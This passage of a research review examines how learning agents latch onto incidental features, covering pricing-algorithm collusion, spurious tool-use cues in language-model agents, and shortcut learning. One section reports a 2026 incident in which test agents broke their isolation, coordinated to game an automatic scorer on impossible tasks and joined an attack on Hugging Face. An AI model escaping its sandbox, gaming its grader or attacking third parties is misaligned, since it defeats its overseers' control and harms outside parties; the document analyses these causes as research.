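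The dispute affects what regulators should do. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts the punishment explanation and proposes detecting and dismantling the punishments. That wouldn't help with memoryless sellers, because they don't punish each other. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes a recommendation by the economists Brown and MacKay to ban algorithms that base their prices on competitors' prices. Such a ban would make retaliation harder, but it would also rule out exact updating. It would still allow programs that ignore their rivals, which can make the mistake in the opening example.

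Economists also disagree about what counts as "collusion". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word for any prices above the competitive level, but notes that others reserve it for cases where the firms' behaviour jointly sustains those prices.

### Timing and speed

In most of these simulations, both sellers change their prices at the same moment, which is unusual in retail. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied how often the sellers' updates coincided. When memoryless sellers updated at independent times, their profits fell to about the competitive level, except when they experimented so much that random high prices raised profits.

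In the example with two prices, a seller that switches from low to high now earns only 1 until its rival's next update. It therefore learns how little a high price earns against a low-priced rival, something it rarely learned when both sellers switched together. Conjeaud and colleagues confirmed the effect by changing the timing partway through a run. Sellers that had been alternating between high and low prices drifted into charging the low price most of the time.

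Sellers that could see each other's current prices kept their profits high regardless of when they updated their own, but sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update did so only when most updates were simultaneous. The researchers identified punishment by how sellers responded to forced price cuts, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's objections apply here too. The finding about profits doesn't depend on that interpretation.

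Another criticism is that these programs learn too slowly to matter. Hansen and colleagues give 15 minutes as an example of how long a period might last, and at that rate their two million periods would take 57 years. Asker and colleagues' sellers would all settle within 48 days at the same rate, so the criticism is much stronger for some algorithms than for others.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) agrees that Q-learning is too slow for live markets, but notes that firms can train a program beforehand in self-play. It predicts that the resulting strategies will work well with many opponents. The rematched sellers are evidence against this, because they lost most of their coordination when paired with an opponent they had not trained with. If they keep learning, they need tens of thousands more periods to rebuild it, and they earn less in the meantime. However, if two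 competing firms bought programs that had trained together, the high prices would carry over immediately.

Some critics also doubt that firms would choose such poor algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) notes that some earlier results came only from algorithms whose ability to explore was deliberately limited. That criticism applies more to Asker and colleagues' first method than to UCB, which is close to the best choice for a lone seller. A firm could adopt UCB for good reasons and overlook that it has a rival.

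### Evidence from real markets

Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of coinciding experiments in price records for 830 best-selling products on Amazon, collected in 2014 and 2015. For each product, the correlation between the prices of the two most prominent sellers tended to be close to either 0 or 1, as in the simulations. The top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers where demand, estimated from the flow of new reviews, was steadiest.

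This fits the theory, but the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs. Shared changes in wholesale costs, for example, could also make prices move together. Price correlations were highest between sellers that an earlier study had not identified as using algorithms to follow competitors' prices. Those sellers may have used algorithms that did not use competitors' prices, or no algorithm at all.

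Fuel markets offer some evidence about timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies suggest this rule led to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also publishes fuel prices for consumers but lets stations choose when to change them. A 2026 study found that publishing prices there increased competition. This contrast is consistent with the simulations, but it doesn't show that pricing programs misread the effect of their own prices, because people can also coordinate more easily on a common schedule.

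Sellers may also use language models to set prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions a 2024 study in which pricing algorithms developed from large language models behaved similarly to the learning algorithms that reach high prices. Such a model doesn't necessarily keep a running estimate of the profit from each price, so coupling between estimates may not be the cause of the high prices. The model could also be retaliating, or following ideas about pricing from its training text. Rematching the models and varying when they change prices would help separate these explanations.

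## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the learners described so far knew nothing about their task when training began. A language model starts with many associations from human text, and developers use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent that searches the web, runs code and works through long tasks. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can tie searching to an irrelevant label even when it already knows what a search engine is for, and that knowing what the label suggests makes the problem worse.

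### A label that triggers a web search

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and gave it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions suited to search and 500 maths problems suited to Python. In each training run, they attached one cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other.

Three of the cues suggested searching: a line resembling a web-index entry, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look things up. Three others suggested writing code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell. None of the cues affects whether a question needs a tool.

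After training the model with the search-like cues, the researchers gave it maths problems with and without the cues and compared how often it called the search tool.

| Cue | Harder maths, with cue | Harder maths, without | School maths, with cue | School maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

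The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue raised the rate by at most 1.8 points.

In the case with the largest increase, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the cue and 84.4 per cent without it. An agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so a developer who checks only final answers could easily miss the habit.

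### Why only some cues took hold

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to each question (eight in this study) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. Four of the eight answers use search, and three of those are right, while only one of the other four is right. The average score is 0.5, so the searching answers total $3 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1$ relative to the average, and the others total −1. The update makes searching more likely given everything in the prompt, including the label. If two answers in each set of four are right, both totals are zero and the update doesn't strengthen the association between the label and searching.

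This may explain why the code-like cues had little effect. During training, the model's accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on maths problems. If using Python rarely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, training would have only weakly reinforced Python use and the cues that came with it.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the cues, attaching the code-like ones to factual questions and the search-like ones to maths. The table shows how much each cue changed the rate of unneeded tool calls, in percentage points.

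| Training questions that carried the cue | Cue suits the tool | Cue suits the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (the agent learned to search) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Maths (the agent made little progress) | −0.3 to +5.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |

The changes in the bottom row are no larger than those in models trained without cues. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms the association only for a tool it has learned to use well, and that a cue that fits the tool makes the association much stronger. The model presumably connected "web index" with searching before this training began, which would give that cue an advantage over a notebook header.

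The evidence about fit is stronger than the evidence about competence, because the study had only one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, and these also differed in subject and tool. A model that did learn to use Python would provide a fairer test.

The researchers also varied the share of training questions with answer tags that were factual. When the share was 80 per cent, the tags raised the search rate on the harder maths by 11.7 points, but they had no effect when it was 70 per cent. The boat race agents' bias, by contrast, rose gradually with the bias in their training. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the apparent threshold between 70 and 80 per cent may be partly due to chance.

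### Charging for unnecessary calls

The reward in these runs depended only on the final answer, so a needless search cost nothing, just as following the expert bot cost the sphere agent nothing in training. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary. The total reward became

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer with one needless search therefore earns 0.5, and with two it earns nothing.

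With this reward, the cues raised the search rate on maths by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. But these results cover only maths problems, where never searching is the right policy. The judge also counts a search as unnecessary if a competent model could answer without it, which may be true of many factual questions. The penalty could therefore have discouraged searching in general. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

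This is a single-agent result, and the researchers chose the cues. The study did not test teams of language-model agents, where much of each agent's prompt may be text that other agents wrote. In such a team, a teammate's formatting habit could act as the same kind of cue as the web-index line.

### Populations that settle on a name

The best controlled evidence about groups comes from models that received no further training. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt records its last five games but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a population.

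For each of the four models tested, including Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population settled on one letter. The agents adapted only through the record in their prompts, while their weights stayed fixed, so a new copy with an empty record would start without the convention. The agents trained on Hanabi, by contrast, store their conventions in their weights.

All ten letters were equally good, but some became the convention much more often than others. The two Llama 3 models chose certain letters more often from their first move. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference on their first move, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others.

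Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on its first move, which is consistent with no preference. It almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third game, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight equally likely histories.

Nearly four fifths of this tilt came from agents that had failed once with each letter. Those that had tried M and then Q chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, and those that had tried Q and then M chose M 54.9 per cent of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, these two figures would add up to 100. As more agents choose M, choosing M becomes more likely to succeed, and the tilt grows as it did for the pair that responded to the red and green light.

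Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. An agent's first move was unbiased, but its response to certain histories was already lopsided. A tester could find this by giving those histories to a single copy, though it is hard to know which histories a group will produce.

The strength of the bias also affected how easily a stubborn minority could overturn a convention. The minority had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any outside pressure.

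### Agents that gave up their own score

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the agents' actions and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

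Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together to find a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Some ran experiments for the group even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Several described this in their written reasoning as altruistic or as help for their "peers". METR noticed no attempts to benefit from others' work without contributing.

It is less clear how much these agents gave up. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of passing its own task, and its experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of $N$ other agents by $\delta$ each. If the agent counts only its own score, it loses $p$ by volunteering, but if it counts everyone's scores equally, it should volunteer whenever $N\delta > p$. With 300 others and $\delta = 0.001$, that means volunteering whenever its own chance of passing is below 30 per cent. But if $p$ is close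 to zero, the agent gives up almost nothing by volunteering under either rule.

Many of the volunteers estimated their own $p$ as near zero because they had seen answers in a way they wrongly expected the scorer to penalise, or because they had little computing budget left. One with a very large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which still expected to pass, cancelled a planned experiment because it judged the risk too great for the benefit.

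Helping others was also a minority motive for joining the attack. METR had other AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

### The conjecture about cooperative training

Soon after the reports appeared, a commentator outside OpenAI conjectured that the models had learned to sacrifice themselves in cooperative multi-agent training. When agents share a reward, an agent can earn more by failing its own task if this helps the others enough. The habit could then persist in a test where each agent has a separate score.

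A formula that OpenAI used years ago, when it trained agents to play the video game Dota 2 in teams, shows how much sharing this requires. Each agent's reward was a mixture of its own reward $r_i$ and the team's average $\bar r$:

$$\tilde r_i = (1-\tau)\,r_i + \tau\,\bar r .$$

Suppose five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard task. If one explores instead of attempting the task, the others each have a 30 per cent chance. The explorer's own expected reward falls by 0.1, but the team's average rises from 0.10 to 0.24. With weight $\tau$ on the team average, the explorer's mixed reward changes by $-0.1(1-\tau) + 0.14\tau$, which is positive when $\tau$ is above about 0.42. Training would reinforce the sacrifice above that value and discourage it below.

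On this account, the presence of other agents is an incidental feature. Helping them increased the model's reward in training because the agents shared a reward, but if peers were present whenever reward was shared, the model could learn to help whenever peers are present.

OpenAI's own technical report on the incident gives some support to part of the conjecture. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models to communicate through a collaboration tool. It also found rare cases in training where agents without the tool improvised other ways to collaborate, and training then reinforced this. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool. That would explain why agents looked for each other, but not why some gave up their own chances.

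In its description of this training, OpenAI does not explain how it divided reward among the agents, including whether agents with separate tasks ever shared a reward or whether a helper's reward depended on the result of the agent that delegated work to it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Agents might share information even if each had been rewarded only for its own result. Suppose agents that read others' notes also tend to post their own. If reading helps them succeed, the update strengthens posting too, because posting accompanied the reward. This ordinary misplaced credit could lead agents to help others when doing so barely lowers their own reward. It would not lead them to sacrifice their own success, because runs in which they failed would score below average.

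Obedience could explain some of the sacrifices. Models trained to carry out work for a coordinating agent may learn to follow assignments without checking whether they benefit. In July, a leading agent assigned recruiters, which pressed others to volunteer. One recruit reasoned that it should obey the collective. But some of the earliest risky experiments began without an assignment. The model may also have learned ideas about loyalty and sacrifice from human writing.

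The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find other agents unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that did may therefore have been unusually receptive to what they read, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how a typical agent would respond to its peers.

A controlled comparison could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, varying only the multi-agent setup. Each copy would work alone, collaborate for separate rewards, collaborate for a shared reward, or take assignments from a coordinator. Researchers would then stop the training, score each agent individually, and give it the option of failing its own task to benefit others. The test should vary how likely the agent is to pass and whether anyone asks it to volunteer.

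| Explanation | Training that should produce volunteers | Do they volunteer with a good chance of passing? | Do they volunteer unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward generalised | Shared reward only | Yes, if others gain enough | Yes |
| Nothing left to lose | Any | No | Possibly |
| Obedience to assignments | Mainly work for a coordinator | Yes | No |
| Ideas from human writing | Any, including none | Possibly | Possibly |

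The comparison between shared and separate rewards matters most for the conjecture. If agents trained either way were equally willing to volunteer, sharing the reward could not be the cause.

METR has called for inquiries into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an inquiry into the July incident would require OpenAI's training records and saved versions of the model, which METR's investigators could not query. Outside researchers could run the comparison on a small open model, which would show whether shared reward can produce this kind of sacrifice, but not whether it did in July.

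## Why lightly constrained learners settle on incidental features

The eight cases differ in where the correlation came from, what the agents could observe and whether the association did any harm.

| Case, and what behaviour came to depend on | Origin of the correlation | What the agent could observe | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race: a partner's colour | The population of bots | Colours, badges and rowing | Helped the first choice in biased communities; did damage once colour predicted nothing |
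| Sphere world: the bot's path | A training partner that was always right | The bot, the spheres and the latest reward, but not the order | Helped with an expert; did damage with an anti-expert |
| Tool use: a label in the prompt | The training questions | The whole prompt | Needless searches, with little change in accuracy |
| Foraging: a harmless berry's colour | The experimenters' taboo and the agents' learned punishing | Berries and other agents' marks, but not its own mark | Small loss for the individual; temporary gain for the group |
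| Referential games: low-level image detail | The shared images and the agents' adaptation to each other | The photographs | Harmless to the score, but the symbols did not reliably stand for objects |
| Prediction Game: partners' fixed habits | The agents' adaptation to each other | Neighbours' last actions, or nothing | Helped with training partners; scores halved with replacements |
| Hanabi: private meanings of hints | The agents' adaptation to each other | The partner's cards and all hints | Helped with training partners; did damage with strangers |
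| Pricing: a rival's simultaneous price changes | The sellers' adaptation to each other | In the simplest programs, only the seller's own price and profit | Raised the sellers' profits at the buyers' expense |

Much of the damage appeared only when the partners or surroundings changed, so the agents had little incentive during training to drop the association. An explanation has to cover two situations. In the sphere world, a more careful rule would not have increased the agents' reward, because the expert was always right. In the boat race, tracking individual partners would have increased it, but the agents mostly failed to learn how.

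### Many policies with the same reward

Suppose the warehouse robot can see whether a bay's shutter is up and whether its door is yellow, and must decide whether to enter. If the shutter is up exactly when the door is yellow throughout training, the robot sees only two of the four possible combinations. Four policies behave identically on those two: enter if the shutter is up, enter if the door is yellow, enter only if both are true, or enter if either is true. They differ only at a closed bay with a yellow door or an open bay with a door of another colour.

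If an agent has two actions and sees $N$ of $M$ possible observations in training, $2^{M-N}$ policies behave identically in training. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 observations. If the agent sees 100 of them, about $10^{278}$ policies earn the same reward. Raw images allow far more observations, and a general-purpose network can represent a great many of the policies that fit.

Machine-learning researchers call a problem underspecified when many different models fit its data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where models with equally good test scores behaved very differently in deployment. Testing on fresh data from the same source doesn't help, because the models score equally well on that too. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022)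 measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions elsewhere. The larger this number, the more the result depends on arbitrary and random factors, such as the network's starting weights.

A few contrary cases in training may not be enough to stop a learner from relying on an incidental feature, as with rare anti-experts in the sphere world. Yang and colleagues measure this reliance by the gap between the error rate in the worst group of cases and the average error rate, where each group combines one right answer with one value of the feature. If a robot judges bays by their paint and 1 per cent of the bays it meets are closed and yellow, its average error rate is 1 per cent, but its error rate on closed yellow bays is 100 per cent, a gap of 99 percentage points.

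Researchers who study image classifiers call such features shortcuts, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the term still has no agreed formal definition. The paper proposes a comparative definition, in which one feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly favours the first when the two conflict.

### What decides between them

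When several policies earn the same reward, other properties of the features determine which one an agent learns. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial data sets with two features, a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive but easier to extract. One way they did this was to multiply the shortcut by a larger number than the core feature before mixing both into the network's 100 inputs.

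When both features were right equally often, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was right less often. In a version with images, a standard vision network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger of two shapes, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better guide. In the boat race, a player's colour probably takes up more of the image than its four-pixel badge.

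Networks without a nonlinear step between input and output had little of this bias. In the artificial data sets, the cues sometimes conflicted, and a linear learner can use such conflicts to correct its weights, as the robot did after it met closed yellow bays. The linear learner in the earlier example gave three quarters of the credit to yellow paint instead of the shutter because those two cues always matched, so it had no conflicts to learn from. Adding a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce a bias despite the conflicts.

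The order in which a network learns features also affects how it represents them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two properties of a string of 32 bits: an easy one, the value of one bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in its internal activity. That share kept growing long after the network had mastered the easy property, especially while it was learning the hard one.

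When the researchers taught the hard property first, the difference shrank but didn't disappear. They think part of the remaining difference arises because a network can compute a hard property in several ways. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. These results concern what a network represents, which need not match what it acts on. Here the network's outputs were correct for both properties despite the imbalance.

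In reinforcement learning, a feature must also lead to reward before the agent can learn to use it. Following the expert bot and choosing purple partners brought reward almost at once, but using badges did not. The agent can therefore settle on the easy policy even if the harder one would eventually earn more reward.

### When the agent's own routine misleads it

The classifiers in these studies learned from fixed sets of examples, but a reinforcement learner produces its own examples by acting, so its habits affect which features seem reliable. This causes policy confounding, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) defines formally and demonstrates in a simulated maze.

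At the start of the maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel right and pick the goal of the same colour to earn 1 point. It loses 1 point for picking the wrong goal and 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it receives a record of past observations as memory.

An agent that hasn't settled on a route needs to remember the signal. Once it always goes up after green and down after purple, its location shows which signal it saw, because it is only on the upper path if the signal was green. The agent can then forget the signal and pick the goal by location without losing any reward.

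To test for this, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that slid the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. The trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. After such a slide, an agent that relies only on location will always choose the wrong goal, while guessing would be right half the time. The agents' scores in the icy maze rose at first during training, then fell as they committed to fixed routes.

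For the formal definition, let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the agent takes into account, such as its location alone. A policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some states and some action $a_t$,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq \Pr\nolimits^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t).$$

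The first line concerns the reward and the second what the agent sees next. The left-hand sides describe what happens while the agent follows $\pi$. The symbol "do", from the theory of causal inference, means setting those variables by hand and allowing every state that fits them, including states that $\pi$ never visits. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual route to the green goal always earns 1 point there, but an agent placed there by hand may earn or lose 1 point, depending on the signal.

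Rare mistakes reduce the agent's reward too little to correct the habit, but Suau and colleagues found that training on more varied experience helped. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which apply Q-learning with a neural network, learn from a store of past experience. DQN agents coped with the ice when the store held 100,000 steps, including many from before the agent had settled on a route. With a store of 10,000 steps, they got worse unless they kept taking random actions 10 per cent of the time.

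Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that learns only from recent experience, failed the test. It passed when random actions replaced 20 per cent of the agent's own during training. The same noise wasn't enough in another small environment, where the agent must fetch a key before opening a door.

Policy confounding can occur even when the agent sees all the relevant information. In a third environment, the agent could see both its row and its column, but it learned to ignore the row because its usual route stayed in the top row. A policy can also make an otherwise irrelevant variable useful, such as the time step the StarCraft teams relied on.

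The definition covers a single agent in a fixed environment. When several agents learn, the correlation can also come from the other agents' policies. In the pricing example, the high price looked better only because the two sellers' prices moved together. A program that set its own price by coin flip, which corresponds to "do" here, would learn that the low price earns more.

### How the advantage function weakens the habit

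Many policy-gradient methods already include a step that can weaken policy confounding. Instead of the raw return, they use the advantage of an action, which is its expected return minus the average return in that situation:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Programmers subtract $V$ to make learning less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, shows that it also changes how much the agent learns from rare situations. If the agent estimates $V$ from $\Phi(s)$ alone, the advantage equals

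$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde Q\big).$$

Here $P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, among the situations that look the same to it under $\Phi$. The term $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other state-action pairs in those situations. The first factor is close to 0 for routine experience and close to 1 for rare experience.

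In the world with the key, the agent earns a point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without. Suppose its value estimate depends only on its location. Stepping right from the last cell before the door always has a raw value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Chance that it has the key at the last cell | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
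|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, it has the key on nearly all its visits to the last cell. Updates based on raw values keep reinforcing going right there, and a visit without the key produces no update to counter this. With updates based on advantages, visits with the key have little effect by then, while a rare visit without it strongly discourages going right. Training is therefore less likely to overwrite what the network learned earlier about the key.

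Subtracting $V$ doesn't change the average update over all possible experience. It helps because the agent learns from limited batches, many of which contain no visit without the key. Larger batches also helped in two of the three worlds but had little effect in the maze.

Agents that learned from advantages did well in both the original and altered versions of all three worlds, while agents that learned from raw values failed in the altered ones. In the maze, the successful agents also kept taking varied routes, so their location never reliably indicated the signal.

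The 2023 agents trained with PPO failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suspects they failed because of a common programming choice, rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which restores the strength of the routine updates. His own agents also failed when he added this rescaling.

The evidence comes from three small environments designed to expose the problem, and Suau claims no guarantee. The method also needs training data with some exceptions to the unintended association, so that it can amplify them. If every open bay in training has a yellow door and no closed bay does, no batch contains an example that distinguishes the door's color from whether the bay is open.

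### Is the size of the network to blame?

A very small learner can also form associations with irrelevant features. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (Gabora, 1992) describes a simulated animal called Wanderer, which has five sensors, one unit that drives it to explore for food, one that holds it back for fear of predators, and one that controls movement. Food appears only near trees and predators only near a certain kind of rock, while the sun predicts neither.

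Whenever food or a predator appears, Wanderer strengthens the connection between each feature present and the corresponding drive. After 200 steps in a world with both food and predators, the weight from trees to the food drive was 0.091 and the weight from rocks to the fear drive was 0.170. The spurious weights ranged from 0.046 to 0.112, so at least one was stronger than the valid weight from trees to food. In another run, the sun happened to be out when Wanderer first found food, and the agent later explored more when the sun came out.

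In a run with many predators and no food, Wanderer learned to associate all three features with danger and stopped moving. Because the features change only when Wanderer moves, it stayed motionless for the rest of the run.

Wanderer's learning rule is partly responsible for the link between sunny days and food, because the rule can never lower a weight. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a sunny day without food would have weakened that link. The simulation shows that an association with an irrelevant feature can form without a large network, but it doesn't show that network size makes no difference.

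The pricing programs are better evidence that unintended associations can form without a large network or raw images. Some of these programs store only one average per price and still misjudge the effect of their own prices. The blind agents in the Prediction Game also developed shared habits, though they received no input.

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) varied the depth of the agents' networks. They placed ten simulated chicks in a virtual world, each with its own camera and network. The agents were rewarded for seeing things they had predicted wrongly, with a small penalty for moving, and received no reward for staying together. The other agents were the least predictable part of the scene, so the researchers expected them to attract attention.

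The agents learned to gather in groups. On a scale where 0 means tightly clustered and 1 means randomly scattered, they scored 0.40 in a natural-looking landscape, whereas agents raised alone scored 1.19. Grouping appeared with visual networks of 2, 4 and 15 layers. It failed to appear only when the reward for surprise was at its lowest level.

In a further experiment, each agent trained with one moving object. After the researchers switched off learning, the agent spent more time near that object than near one of another colour or shape. The object's appearance had accompanied the reward for surprise, but its unpredictable movement was more likely to have caused that reward. This is only indirect evidence about incidental features, because the study didn't test a misleading feature against a causal one.

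Hermann and colleagues found that deeper classifiers relied more on the shortcut. Depth can therefore make the problem worse, at least in classification, but a small network won't necessarily avoid it.

### What constraints cost

Memory makes better policies available to an agent but doesn't ensure that it learns them. In the maze, the agents had a record of the signal but stopped using it. In the boat race, memory helped the agents surprisingly little.

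Memory works better when designers build it for a specific purpose. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on four tasks where a hidden variable, fixed for each episode, determined the best behaviour. Adding a network with memory to infer that variable from the episode so far raised average success from 74.7 to 98.7 per cent. But the designers had to know that the variable existed and build a component to infer it.

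A stricter constraint is to hide suspect inputs. The same survey tested this in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The researchers added eight inputs to the four physical measurements. The added inputs indicated the best action during training but became random noise in the test. One agent received all 12 inputs, and another received only the four physical measurements.

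| Pole | All 12 inputs: training | All 12 inputs: test | Four inputs: training | Four inputs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The restricted agent lost no performance in the test. With the heavy pole, however, it scored 144 points lower in training than the agent with the extra inputs, so hiding a feature can remove useful information if the correlation would have lasted. More importantly, the restricted agent did not discover that the eight hidden inputs were misleading. The researchers knew which inputs to hide because they had planted them.

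In a real task, a designer may not know which inputs are incidental, and some features can't be removed without hurting performance. Without the expert bot, the sphere agent learned nothing. A Hanabi agent that couldn't see hints would have no way to cooperate. In the boat race, hiding colour would prevent discrimination by colour, but in the community where 75 per cent of purple players cooperate, it would also lower the expected total from about 23 to 21 for an agent that keeps good partners.

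Hiding an input can also create a false association. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with limited vision learned an Atari game from recordings of an expert that could see everything. The expert had presumably played shots to the centre when the opponent was out of place, but the learner couldn't see the opponent's position, so those shots looked more effective than they were. Learning from these recordings made standard agents worse.

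A third approach is to build in causal structure. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) uses the video game Pong, where the opponent's paddle tends to be level with the ball. An agent can reach the maximum score in training while relying on the paddle's position instead of the ball's. Replacing the raw image with a list of objects and their positions doesn't help, because the paddle and the ball still move together. The paper's method models which variables affect which others, using the internal state of the game's emulator, which has no equivalent for a robot or a trading program.

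Knowing the causal structure also helps less with conventions. An experimenter who switched the red and green light by hand would find that this changes which action is rewarded, because the partner responds to the light. Eating the taboo berry likewise causes punishment. A causal model of the environment that includes the co-players would therefore contain both features. Ruling them out requires predicting what would happen with different co-players, which takes some idea of how those co-players might behave.

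### Changing the network or changing the task

The cases more strongly support changing the task. In the Prediction Game, networks that had not used their observations began to do so when some partners stopped adapting to them. The boat race agents chose partners by behaviour once a crown made good behaviour visible. In both experiments, the researchers changed what the agents encountered in training without changing the network.

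*CUPID* (2025) reports a similar result in robotics. A robot learned from human demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally unless another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations, horizontal pulls often occurred against a white background. Against that background, the robot pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. After the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84 per cent.

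This robot learned by imitating people instead of from reward, and it had no co-players. But the example shows that designers don't always have to identify the misleading feature in advance. It may be enough to find which training examples lead to failure, though designers can do this only after they have observed failures.

Changing the task also has drawbacks. Suau and colleagues point out that random exploration can be unsafe outside a simulator, and that too much noise changes which policy is best. Near a cliff, for example, an agent that often takes random steps should follow a longer route, farther from the edge, than one that never does.

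The network still matters, since agents without memory did worse against the cycling bots. A designer needs a network that can represent the better policy, a training task in which that policy earns more reward, and a learning method that doesn't discard the rare experiences that show that it is better.

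## How such associations are detected and predicted

Designers have to find out that an agent relies on the wrong feature before they can change the task, and ordinary scores are a poor way to detect this. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between an open bay and a closed one in each episode, and exactly one of them has a yellow door. The yellow door is on the open bay in 99 per cent of episodes. A robot that looks for the raised shutter and a robot that looks for yellow paint then choose differently in 1 episode out of 100, compared with 50 out of 100 in a balanced test, where the yellow door is on the open bay only half the time.

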